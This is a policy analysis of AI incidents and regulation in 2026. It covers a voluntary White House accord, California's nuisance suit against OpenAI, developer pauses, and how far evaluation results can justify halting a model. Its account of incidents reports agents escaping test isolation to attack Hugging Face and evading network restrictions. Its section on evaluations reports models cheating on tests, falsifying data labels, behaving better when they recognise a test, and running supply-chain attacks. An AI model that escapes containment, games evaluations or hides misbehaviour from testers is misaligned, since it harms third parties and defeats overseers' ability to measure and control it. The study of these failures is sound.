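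The federal government chose an agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

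The events of the summer clearly influenced the text. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the published summaries mention no penalty and no finding that would oblige a company to stop. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the document leaves open whether its measures could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

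### California's public nuisance suit

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. The state says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and ignored or missed signs of escape.

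California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website might count as one loss of control, and so might the whole Hugging Face attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so nobody outside the company can yet tell which cases were serious.

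The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. But OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and that it then contacted Hugging Face. The dispute bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all, which a court may have to decide.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law through unlawful conduct and misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

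Bonta is asking for civil penalties, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders against further violations. The penalties alone would be minor for OpenAI. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations by each of the two named companies would cost $400,000 in total, although a court could count many more if it treated each misleading statement or misled customer as a separate violation. The court orders matter more, because a judge could bar OpenAI only from running cyber evaluations without proper isolation, or could require a broader halt until the company had better controls.

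In its nuisance claim, California asks a judge to act on future risk, as the Eighth Circuit did when it ordered Reserve Mining to end its discharges without proof that they had made anyone ill. California has the advantage of a break-in that has already happened. It still has to show that the danger continues, and OpenAI can answer that it has since shut down the model responsible and rebuilt its test systems. The state would reply by pointing to the later incidents, including unauthorised access to databases and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

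OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins, though far fewer than 80. Comparing the totals would be unfair without knowing how hard each company looked and what it counted. A suit that relies so heavily on a company's own admissions could also make competitors slower to disclose their own break-ins.

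Bonta sued OpenAI even though California depends on the AI industry. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Roughly half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, which gives California officials a reason to prefer safer testing over a long shutdown.

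No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November. News reports of the suit, and of Anthropic's delay two weeks later, don't mention any government ordering a developer to halt because of the break-ins. Advocacy groups have asked for more. According to a headline linked from Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, they have sued AI companies to freeze their models. Those groups will probably have trouble showing standing and likely harm, as described earlier, while a state attorney general can largely avoid both requirements.

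### What the developers stopped

Developers made the other stops themselves. The table lists them with the June order for comparison.

| Month in 2026 | What stopped | Who decided | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Internal finding about its cyber abilities |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with Fable 5 off for 18 days | US Commerce Department | Test finding by Amazon researchers |
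| July | ExploitGym, and the research model behind the break-in | OpenAI | A security alert, then the link to Hugging Face |
| August | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | OpenAI | The break-in |
| September | Training, testing and use of the most capable models with tools | OpenAI | An agent that evaded network restrictions |
| September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal finding about unauthorised behaviour |
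| November | Training of the next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new advanced models | Anthropic | No specific finding |

#### Stops after an incident

OpenAI began ending its ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July, before it knew of the link to Hugging Face. After learning of it, OpenAI took larger steps. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation entirely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, though it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible and of models derived from it. Earlier, on 27 June, similar activity with no known victim had not led it to stop any runs.

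In August OpenAI extended the halt to models it was preparing for release. For two weeks it paused their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The break-in may not account for all of this caution, because the company was also preparing to launch its Astra model and cited Astra's abilities as a separate reason for tightening its safeguards.

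On 20 September an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other work that gave its most capable models access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI had become quicker to stop work since June, when it judged that a compromise of its own systems did not require a halt. The unauthorised query in September was a much smaller event, but it appears to have contributed to a broad pause.

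OpenAI alone decided when to restart after these stops. It had resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, which led to the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They would put little trust in a power to stop that nobody has used or tested. By that standard, OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of control than any of its written policies, though nobody outside the company could have imposed it.

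#### Stops on an internal finding

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company based the decision on its own testing, not on an attack, so this is the clearest case of 2026 in which a developer held back a model over a latent hazard. The restriction was easier than a recall because the public had never had the model.

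OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The evidence was internal, but OpenAI probably took unauthorised behaviour in a test more seriously after the break-in, because its own agents had recently attacked someone. OpenAI was also under investigation in California and had just paused its training, so releasing a model with that fault would have been unusually hard to defend.

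#### A stop with no specific finding

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone early training of its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had prompted it, Scripps News reported. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later models.

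The timing makes the announcement more credible. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and its value then fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Amodei called the delays costly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. If that is right, Anthropic now loses roughly as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

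The commitment is still limited. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He said he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him, which leaves the judgement with Anthropic. He also asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. A regulator would have had trouble ordering the same delay on the same evidence, because Anthropic had no new finding about the model it postponed. The Hesse ministry lost the Biblis case because it similarly relied on an accident elsewhere.

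### Why June and July ended differently

In June a test finding led to a forced halt three days after the models launched. In July OpenAI disclosed a real break-in, and California asked a court to intervene 118 days later. If governments mainly needed visible harm before acting, one would expect a faster response to the break-in than to the test finding.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had already stopped. It had blocked the evaluation by the time it disclosed its role on 21 July, and four days later it had stopped all work on the model responsible, so an order to halt either would have changed little. According to David Sacks, whose account is unconfirmed, Anthropic had refused to act before the June order. If he was right, officials may simply compel companies that will not act themselves. The NRC similarly let some owners shut their reactors voluntarily in 1979.

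Commerce's power to require a licence for foreign access also suited the Fable 5 case better than the July attack. People all over the world were using Fable 5, but only a few OpenAI employees had access to the model behind most of the attack. Commerce could have barred the foreigners among them and restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product. Neither step would have removed the danger, because an American engineer could have run the same test in the same faulty environment. A regulator that licensed AI testing could have ordered OpenAI to stop until it had proper isolation. No such regulator existed, so Bonta had to rely on a general business law and an old nuisance doctrine, both of which require a judge.

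Officials may also have treated only the June case as a matter of national security. In June they described a cyber weapon and foreign users, while the July attack ran from one American company's servers to another's. The administration presents AI as a contest with China, in which denying a model to foreigners protects the American lead and stopping an American company's training reduces it. This would explain both decisions, but it is an inference from what officials said about other things, and it fits poorly with later reports of agents probing government websites, which would normally interest security officials.

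The role of political favour is harder to assess. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when Commerce acted against it, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel. Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" in September and said the country should not stifle AI. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July offers a rough check on whether hostility to the company was enough to produce a halt. Anthropic, which had faced the June order, admitted to three real break-ins. That gave the government an excuse for another halt, but no new order appears in reports of the company's disclosures. However, Anthropic had by then promised to cooperate with government testers, and relations may have improved.

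The harm was also remote from most people's lives. Hugging Face's staff had to clean up their systems, but no public service failed and nobody queued for petrol, as people did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The alleged victims were easier to identify in the lawsuits that at least eight states had already filed against OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children and encouraged people to kill themselves. Remote harm may help explain why the break-in led to letters and a voluntary accord, but it cannot explain why the government responded differently in June, when it halted a model without identifying any victim.

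The documents best support the first two explanations. The dates of OpenAI's shutdowns and the terms of the export order are on record, but the motives of federal officials are mostly guesswork. Nobody can separate the effects of security policy from those of politics, because there has been only one compelled halt and one break-in of this scale, and they involved different companies and different kinds of danger. A better test would be a developer that suffered a similar break-in and refused to stop, because the government would then have to find a power that applied to the company's own laboratories.

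## When does a test result justify a halt?

A regulator with the power to halt an AI company's testing would still have to decide which results justified a halt. That decision would depend partly on how often the tests are wrong. In 2026, evaluators published several results that could have overstated a model's danger, understated it, or both.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

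| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's ability, because stealing an answer does not show that the model could have solved the task. Counting it as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Someone worried about hacking could also regard the theft itself as a dangerous ability. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

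The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI checks transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but it warns that its methods may work less well as models improve.

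### Models that notice the test

While cheating mostly makes models look more capable than they are, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more likely to make them look safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Astra may behave differently outside tests. Apollo found that its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

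OpenAI found a similar rise when it reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference in flags was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned suspecting a test, so awareness does not seem to explain the improvement. However, a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

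Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour as well as its reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they added such reasoning. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because the tasks that made the model suspicious may also have differed in other ways.

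Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous, if it behaves carelessly because it believes nothing is real. Either way, the problem may grow with ability. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied how reasoning about being tested increased while OpenAI was training o3 and later models to be more capable. Evaluators can at least check how easily models recognise a particular test, using the method in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

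A test that finds no misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's model Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Attacks on simulated targets

In September, AISI reported tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The model had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise in a simulation where it seemed to have internet access by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated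 reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, gave a lower rate for AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500. Neither account explains the difference between 12% and 29.2%.

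These results could overstate the danger, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks and Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The results could also understate the danger, because AISI tested only a few kinds of bad behaviour. Even a rate of 2 in 500 would mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 similar tasks if it held in real use.

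There is some evidence that models do the same outside simulations. AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

A test result from December also has flaws that could make it overstate or understate the danger. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, and the newer model's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting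 position than intended. But AISI said that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

### How a crack in steel differs

An engineer who finds a crack can use a formula to relate its size to the danger. In the simplest case, a crack of half-length *a* in a wide plate under stress σ, the formula is:

K = σ√(πa)

The crack spreads rapidly when K, the stress intensity at its tip, reaches the steel's toughness, which engineers measure by breaking samples. If the toughness is 100 MPa√m and the stress is 200 MPa, this happens at a crack length of about 16 centimetres. At the same stress, a two-centimetre crack puts K at about a third of the toughness.

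The inputs to a fracture calculation can be wrong, and the Belgian regulator spent months working out whether one brittle sample represented the country's reactors. But measuring a crack doesn't change its length, and engineers have tested the formula by breaking many plates. AI evaluators have no comparable formula for converting an attack rate in a simulation into a chance of harm outside it.

### What one positive result is worth

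Because tests are imperfect, the probability that a positive result is correct depends on how common the hazard is. Suppose 2% of new models have a dangerous tendency, and a test detects 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. The test flags 160 of the dangerous models and 980 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 160 out of 1,140, or about 14%.

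A second test with the same accuracy but different weaknesses would flag 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. The chance that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous would then rise to 128 out of 226, or about 57%.

Repeating the first test is much less useful. If it flags safe models because its instructions are ambiguous, the repeat will wrongly flag most of them again. If all the correct detections and nine in ten of the false alarms recur, the repeat leaves 160 dangerous models and 882 safe ones, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises only to 15%. Running a simulation 500 times similarly gives a precise attack rate for that simulation but cannot show whether the simulation resembles the real world. A second team with its own test environment, or a record of real incidents, would be closer to an independent check.

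The starting probability, called the prior, matters as much as the test:

| Prior chance of a real hazard | After one positive test | After a repeat with the same flaws | After an independent second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 11% |
| 2% | 14% | 15% | 57% |
| 20% | 67% | 69% | 94% |

An accident can therefore make later test results stronger grounds for a halt. Help Net Security reported that by late September Australia's prime minister had confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Anyone who had thought unauthorised attacks very unlikely before the summer had good reason to raise their prior afterwards. The same test result would then justify a stronger response, even if the test was no better.

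Evaluation awareness makes passing results, more than failing ones, less reliable. In the example, a model that passes the test has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught instead notice that they are being tested and behave well, that chance rises to about 1.3%.

### A rule for halting

A regulator does not need to think a hazard probable before halting. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *q* the chance that a real hazard strikes during the period of the proposed halt, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of halting, in the same units as *L*. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *L*. If a halt prevents that loss completely, the regulator should halt when:

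p × q × L > C, or p > C / (q × L)

If *q* is 0.2, *L* is 100 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A prior of 2% is too low to justify a halt, but a single positive test raises the probability to 14%, which is high enough. A regulator who follows the rule would then halt a safe model about six times out of seven, and would still be right to do so on average. The FAA built its forecast for the 737 MAX from similar quantities, but nobody compared it with the cost of a grounding in this way.

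Under this rule, a demand for near-certainty like the one the NRC's Inspector General criticised after Davis-Besse makes sense only if halting would cost almost as much as the loss expected if the hazard is real.

Shortening the halt does not by itself lower the threshold. If the halt in the example lasts ten weeks, a one-week halt causes a tenth of the loss but avoids only about a tenth of the danger. A short halt helps because the regulator can learn something during the week and change course. Suppose it stops the model after the first positive result and runs the independent test. About 80% of the time the second test is negative, *p* falls to 3.5%, and the regulator lifts the halt. Otherwise *p* rises to 57% and the halt continues. Counting the remaining danger from models that the second test misses, this plan has an expected loss of 0.78, compared with 1 for the full ten weeks and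 2.8 for no halt.

That assumes the halt is easy to reverse. If customers leave at once and do not return, even a one-week halt might cost 0.5, and the threshold for that week would be 25%. But when inspectors can only look while the machine is off, as at Davis-Besse, a brief stop can be worth it even below the 5% threshold, because continuing would also mean going without the information.

### Where the rule breaks down

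The rule works only if the loss is finite. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any halt. The same reasoning also counts against a halt, because halting might delay a medicine or a defence that would have prevented some other extinction, and the rule cannot compare two infinite losses. A finite figure allows the comparison, but very small probabilities can still justify a halt. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, so a halt costing $100 billion would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by a little over one in a million. The decision then depends on whether a probability that small is meaningful.

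Priors may also be impossible to estimate. In the example, one positive result reaches the 5% threshold only if the prior was above about 0.65%, so two experts who agreed about the test but put the prior at 0.2% and 2% would disagree about whether to halt. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem may be worse for frontier AI. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and have to estimate only how often a drug causes it, whereas nobody can yet list everything that could go wrong with advanced AI.

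Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. The US Treasury already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a specified Tuesday morning. The method might restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because vague disasters are harder to price than detailed ones. But the physics of the bomb is well understood, and underwriters pricing an AI disaster would have much less to base their estimates on.

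Finally, the rule assumes that the halt removes the danger. If rivals sell models with the same hazard, stopping one model may remove only a share of it, *s*, and the condition becomes:

p × q × s × L > C

If *s* is a quarter, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 20%. If customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the halt could increase the danger. The availability of substitutes was part of the argument over the Fable 5 jailbreak report, since Anthropic said other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities. The threshold also rises if nobody repairs anything during the halt, because the halt may then only postpone the loss.

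### What a false alarm costs

The best-studied harms of halting come from the nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima. In Japan, fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, and people used less electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that this drop in use caused about 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied. It concludes that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident.

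Coal replaced much of the nuclear power that Germany phased out. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Their published 2022 version put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

These are statistical estimates, and nobody can identify the people who died, so the deaths a halt causes can be as hard to see as a latent hazard. Judging whether the halts were mistaken requires comparing these deaths with the deaths the halts prevented, not with those at Fukushima. The number prevented depends on how likely another accident was. The case against the German closures is stronger because the Fukushima accident had revealed no new fault in the German reactors.

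Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that if the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both running a reactor and replacing it with coal. He argued that people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He accepted a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the cost.

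The halting rule answers his objection only if *C* includes the harm a halt causes. When the Commerce Department stopped Mythos 5, it also took the model away from the organisations using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. A two-week shutdown probably did limited damage, but a long one might leave serious flaws open to attackers with other tools. AI companies would have an interest in exaggerating that harm and playing down the hazard.

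### How much evidence should policy wait for?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The paper argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies to address it. It also called for research into marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI.

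Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had also called for more evidence as a way of delaying regulation.

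Casper and colleagues also pointed out that the article had not disclosed five of its 17 authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

The two sides are closer on halts than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone the first kind. They argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind, because those rules produce the missing evidence and impose little burden. A halt belongs to the first kind, so their paper does not argue for stopping a model on weak evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring,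 though Casper and colleagues complain that their proposal gave regulators no particular role in these measures.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a stricter-sounding condition in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thought much stronger government action might well become necessary, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about it to write workable rules. Until then, he favoured limited rules such as transparency requirements. In June he proposed a more specific trigger, a third party's finding of unacceptable risks, which still does not require an accident.

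In the halting rule, "imminent" means a high *q*. Imminence is a poor requirement on its own, because a very large loss can justify a halt even when it is unlikely to happen soon, and waiting for imminence could leave too little time to respond. "Concrete" is easier to defend as a requirement. If nobody can say what is wrong with a model, it is unclear what repair should end the halt, and the developer can't prove that it has fixed the problem.

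The best reply for Bommasani's side is that halts are expensive and some will be wrong, so a regulator should at least know whether the model adds danger beyond that of rival models. Without that comparison, the regulator cannot estimate *s* and may impose the full cost of a halt for little protection.

Casper and colleagues' best reply is that a high standard of evidence gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. They quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in documents a court might later see. If an evaluation could trigger a halt, developers would have another reason not to run it. A regulator that wanted to act on test results would therefore have to require every developer to run the tests, since otherwise the most careful companies would be the easiest to stop.

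## Can rules agreed in advance take the place of an accident?

When the US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model off the market, so each side could pick the standard that suited it. Regulators of older technologies often settle such questions years in advance by writing down a condition that licensees must meet and what must happen if they don't. When a problem turns up, people only have to establish whether the licensee meets the condition.

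A halting rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose product it will stop. Suppose ten companies sell similar AI models, and one will turn out to have a hazard that calls for a halt. The halt would cost that model's maker $2 billion, but it would spare each of the ten companies a $500 million loss in the scandal after a disaster. In advance, each company has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that has to stop, so it expects the rule to cost it $200 million and save it $500 million. Once a test identifies the hazardous model, its maker would lose $2 billion by halting and save only $500 million, so it has good reason to fight the halt. A company that expects to reach the dangerous level before its rivals would put its own odds above one in ten, and may oppose the rule from the start.

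### A broken generator at a reactor

A US reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the owner may run the plant. Congress required them in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before the country had a commercial reactor. Many are limiting conditions for operation, which section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations defines as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". If the plant does not meet one, the owner must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

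The rule for emergency diesel generators is a good example. A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down, so a typical plant has two diesels in case the outside power lines fail. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, both must work. Suppose one fails its monthly test at 8 a.m. on a Monday. Operators have an hour to confirm that the outside lines are available, a day to check that the other diesel does not share the fault, and 72 hours to repair the failed one. If it is still broken at 8 a.m. on Thursday, they must stop the chain reaction by 2 p.m. and have the reactor cold by 8 p.m. on Friday.

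Nobody has to show that the outside power lines are likely to fail that week, because engineers considered that risk when they set the time limit. If a plant lost outside power once in 30 years and the remaining diesel failed to start once in 40 attempts, the chance of losing all power during the three days would be about one in 146,000. If the plant ran for a whole year on one diesel, the chance would be one in 1,200.

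An owner cannot loosen such a limit alone. Several plants have received permission to take up to 14 days to repair a diesel, but they needed a licence amendment, which the NRC announces publicly and outsiders can contest. The NRC can also decline to enforce a time limit in a particular case. The rules also set in advance who may end the halt. An owner may restart once the diesel works, but a plant that exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in its cooling system, needs the NRC's authorisation to restart. At Davis-Besse the NRC had no comparable written criteria for ordering a halt over suspected cracks, and it negotiated a shutdown date instead.

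### Stopping a drug trial

The FDA can halt drug trials under looser conditions. Before giving a new drug to people, a company must send the agency its laboratory and animal data and then wait 30 days. Under section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations, officials can impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. They can do this if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

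In January 2009 the FDA allowed the company Geron to begin the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, for people with spinal cord injuries. That August the agency put the trial on hold because treated animals had developed microscopic cysts at the injury site more often than before. No patient had yet received the cells. Geron did another animal study and developed better tests of the cells' purity, and the FDA lifted the hold in July 2010.

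The FDA did not have to prove that the cysts would harm a patient. It has to explain a hold in writing within 30 days. The company must then answer the concern, and the trial cannot resume until the agency agrees. The power to act on missing data would be especially useful for AI, where a developer might avoid running a test whose result could stop its model. If a missing result were grounds for a halt, the developer would gain nothing by skipping the test.

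A hold on a trial is easier to accept than the withdrawal of a product, since only a small number of participants are waiting for the drug. Congress strengthened the FDA's control over trials in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Although officials needed that disaster to get the rule, they have since used the rule for decades against hazards that had not hurt anyone. No such accident led to the reactor specifications, but nuclear power began as a government monopoly, and companies had to accept the government's conditions to enter the business.

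### Promises by AI developers

AI companies had no such conditions to accept, and in 2023 some began writing their own. In an if-then commitment, a developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will put in place before going further. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer would block such help and protect the model's weights from theft. The developer tests the model for this ability and promises to wait if the safeguards are not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds of this kind and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

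Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the model. The company thus acted on an ambiguous test result without waiting for an accident, and it did not have to halt because the safeguards were ready in time.

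In the policy, Anthropic also pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, as did *The end of voluntary pauses* in the newsletter Transformer, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead it would publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave frontier development to less careful ones.

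That argument has some force if rivals will build the same hazard anyway. But the change made the promise much harder to check. Under the old policy, an outsider who knew the test results and the state of the safeguards could tell whether Anthropic had to stop. Under the new one, the outsider must also know how far ahead Anthropic is, which is a matter of opinion even inside the industry.

Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview in April and postponed the training of its next model in November, but its managers made these decisions without a published rule requiring them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also argued in the November announcement that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own revision in February supports his point.

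### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

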